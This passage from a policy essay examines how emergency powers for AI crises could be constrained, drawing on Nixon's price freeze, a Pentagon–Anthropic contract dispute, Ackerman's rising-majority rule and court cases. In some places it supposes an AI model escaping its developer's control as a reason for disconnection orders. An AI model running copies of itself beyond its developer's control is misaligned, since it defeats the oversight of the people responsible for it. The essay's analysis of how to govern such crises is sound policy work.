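Nixon broke no law, and many economists regard the episode more as bad policy than as an abuse. Congress might also have given him the power in 1971 if he had asked. Already having it let him act by surprise, which matters with a price freeze because companies would otherwise raise their prices while Congress debated it. However, Nixon had promised not to use the power and his opponents had guessed that he wouldn't, and neither the promise nor the guess held once his circumstances changed. Legislators should draft any power on the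 assumption that somebody will eventually use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow every lawful use instead.

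Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might cancel the contract, use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or name the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

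On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law applied only to its customers' work for the Pentagon. The government never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

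The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses that worried Anthropic. It objected that elected officials and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It also argued that a company able to change or restrict its model might do so in the middle of an operation. These are serious arguments, and they would have justified ending the contract and buying from someone else.

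Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. It called the supply-chain designation a punishment for saying so in public. Congress had written the supply-chain laws to address foreign sabotage, and no American company was known to have received such a designation before.

The Pentagon had issued its two designations under different laws, so the case went to two courts. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the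 full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. But the company still remained a designated risk under one law after winning under the other. The dispute gives developers a reason to distrust any new power, even one that seems reasonable as written.

### Triggers and the people who declare an emergency

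A narrow trigger is useful only if somebody other than the person using the power can check the facts. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 has a narrow trigger, since it applies only in a declared war or during an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. But in 2025 Trump claimed that a Venezuelan gang had invaded the United States on its government's orders, and he used the Act to send 137 people to a prison in El Salvador. In Oregon, by contrast, a judge examined Trump's reasons for sending National Guard troops to Portland, found his decision "simply untethered to facts" (quoted in Diamond), and blocked the deployment.

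As a trigger for emergency powers, "copies of the AI are running on machines that the developer doesn't control" would be easier to check than "catastrophic risk". The law could also require officials to write down their evidence before they act, even if they keep the record secret for a few weeks.

Another safeguard is to have one body declare the emergency and another use the power. The Roman Republic did this for about three centuries. A consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named someone else as dictator for up to six months. The arrangement broke down in the first century BC, when Sulla and Caesar used their armies to become dictator without the usual time limit.

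The modern evidence on approval rules is mixed. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that when emergencies are easy to declare, governments declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Combined with Peltz's results, this is discouraging, because procedural hurdles seem to reduce mainly the emergencies that harm democracy least. In the study of 853 declarations, requiring a second chamber's approval was associated with more unlawful declarations. Governments may be skipping the extra step, although any additional rule also creates another way for a declaration to be unlawful.

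Congressional approval may also be a formality. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies if the law required its consent, though the office thought the requirement might lead to fewer or shorter emergencies.

A legislature with a real veto can end an emergency quickly, as South Korea's did in 2024. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of members demand it. Within hours, 190 of the 300 members got into the building and voted unanimously to end it, and Yoon complied before dawn. The rule worked because crowds and parliamentary staff helped keep the building open and, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes, some of the security forces hesitated. A legislature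 can't use its veto if it can't meet, so an AI emergency law should let members vote remotely, over a system that doesn't depend on the networks under attack.

### Automatic expiry and rising majorities

Expiry dates work best when the people who want to keep a power need someone else's approval to extend it. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress didn't extend it and the power ended, although Trump had threatened to declare a national emergency to keep it. Goitein found that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police. A national emergency also has an expiry date, but the president can renew it alone and usually does.

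Requiring a vote in the legislature doesn't guarantee that emergency powers will end either. In 1974 the British Parliament passed a temporary law against terrorism within days of bombings in Birmingham. It kept renewing or replacing the law, and versions of it remained in force until 2001.

Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar at Yale, proposed in 2004 that each renewal of an emergency should need a larger majority than the last. The government could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two months, and successive two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. In the US House of Representatives, with all 435 members voting, these thresholds would be 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes. A government would soon need votes from the opposition, so it would have to keep the opposition informed and avoid using the emergency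 against it.

| Rule | First deadline | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | One year | The president's decision |
| Goitein's proposal | 30 days | Approval by Congress, and again at each renewal |
| Ackerman's proposal | A week or two | A majority that rises from 50% to 80% |
| Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* | Two years at most | The emergency can't continue |

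South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's rule. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it once by a simple majority, and later extensions need 60%. When Covid-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. The minister did so for two years, so the constitution's rising majority requirements were not tested.

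Ackerman's rule could also cause harm in a real emergency, because eventually just over a fifth of the legislature could end a measure that the country still needs. This would matter little for an order against one escaped model, which should rarely need to last two months, but more for a ban on training large models. Such a ban might have to last for years, so it belongs in an ordinary law.

### Courts and compensation

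American courts seldom act as quickly as they did in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman 55 days after he seized the steel mills on 8 April. The challenge to Trump's tariffs took more than ten months to reach a final ruling, and the appeals court took almost seven months to rule on Anthropic's designation. The export order of June 2026 ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

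Judges are more willing to decide what a law permits than whether an emergency is real. Diamond notes that they often treat the second question as political and refuse to answer it. He suggests that courts take a "harder look" when an administration has a record of bad faith, by holding evidence hearings and getting access to internal documents. This could reveal a pretext, but it would slow the case down. For AI shutdowns, it would be better to set a deadline for a first ruling, such as seven days, and fully examine motives later. Congress did something comparable in December 1971, when it created a special appeals court for disputes over price controls.

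Peltz found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and with opposition parties able to investigate the government. An AI law can't create these features of a political system, but it can use them, for instance by giving opposition leaders the same secret briefing on a shutdown that the minister gets.

Compensation should discourage careless orders, since the government has to pay for its mistakes, and it makes companies more willing to obey an order before disputing it. But governments can avoid paying. British forces destroyed an oil company's installations in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. When Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the company was entitled to compensation, Parliament passed a law that retroactively cancelled the right. Compensation also does little to deter officials if it comes too late. The United States interned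 more than 100,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War and agreed to pay survivors $20,000 each in 1988, long after the officials responsible had left office.

An AI law could provide for prompt payment from an existing fund, including to customers such as hospitals. It should exclude developers whose negligence caused the emergency, because paying them would give companies less reason to prevent one.

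### The case for deferring to the executive

The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that most of these safeguards do more harm than good. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency because it has the best information and can act fast and in secret. They say that judges know less, so a judge who overrules officials is as likely to add a mistake as to correct one. They also see no good reason to think that officials' motives are worse in an emergency than in normal times, or that emergency measures generally become permanent. In later work they add that laws barely constrain a modern president, and that the main constraints are elections and public opinion.

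Their argument is persuasive for the first hours of an AI crisis, when a judge could not decide quickly enough whether a model's safeguards had failed. Most of the checks described here also let officials act first. The argument is less persuasive after that, because the claim that the executive is best informed may not hold for AI. In July 2026, the companies knew much more than the government about the attack on Hugging Face. If the developer has the best information, officials are more likely to decide correctly after giving it a hearing.

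Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, answered the point about speed by pointing to emergency rooms, where doctors and nurses follow strict protocols because they are under pressure and a mistake could kill someone. Rules settled in advance can thus make a response faster and safer.

Public opinion may be a weak check on the abuse of emergency powers over AI. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. A president who shut down an unpopular AI company for a bad reason might well gain votes. The harm from emergency measures also tends to fall on groups with few votes, like the Japanese Americans whom the government interned.

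Oren Gross, a legal scholar at the University of Minnesota, has suggested that officials who face a true catastrophe should openly break the law if they must, and then ask the public to forgive or punish them. This keeps the emergency from distorting the law. But it would not work well for AI, because officials usually can't stop a model themselves. They need a cloud company to do it, and its lawyers won't accept a minister's willingness to answer to voters as protection from a lawsuit.

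### A purpose-built law or a stretched one

People who distrust the government can still favour a new emergency law. They can argue that officials without a suitable law will stretch an old one, citing the export order against Anthropic as an example. They can also cite Bjørnskov and Voigt, who found that countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. However, that finding comes from a simple comparison of two groups of countries that may differ in other ways.

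Critics reply that new powers tend to add to old ones rather than replace them. The history of the law on foreign economic threats supports both sides. Congress passed it in 1977 because presidents had used a 1917 law to regulate the American economy in peacetime. The new law did confine the old one to wartime. But presidents soon treated the new law as a routine tool of foreign policy, although it requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In 2015 the Obama administration declared that Venezuela posed such a threat, but one of its officials explained that Venezuela did not really threaten national security and that the wording was standard for such orders.

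Distrust of these powers now crosses party lines. In a chapter for a Cato Institute handbook, Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would repeal emergency powers wherever Congress can respond in time. By that test, the power to order an escaped model disconnected could remain, because it may be needed within hours.

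An AI emergency law can also bar officials from using other laws to shut down a model inside the United States. This ban would give a company a much stronger case in court. In the steel case, several justices gave weight to the fact that Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories during strikes. But a president might still ignore the ban. Congress made a 1978 law the exclusive route for wiretapping in intelligence cases, yet after the September 11 attacks President George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps outside it for years.
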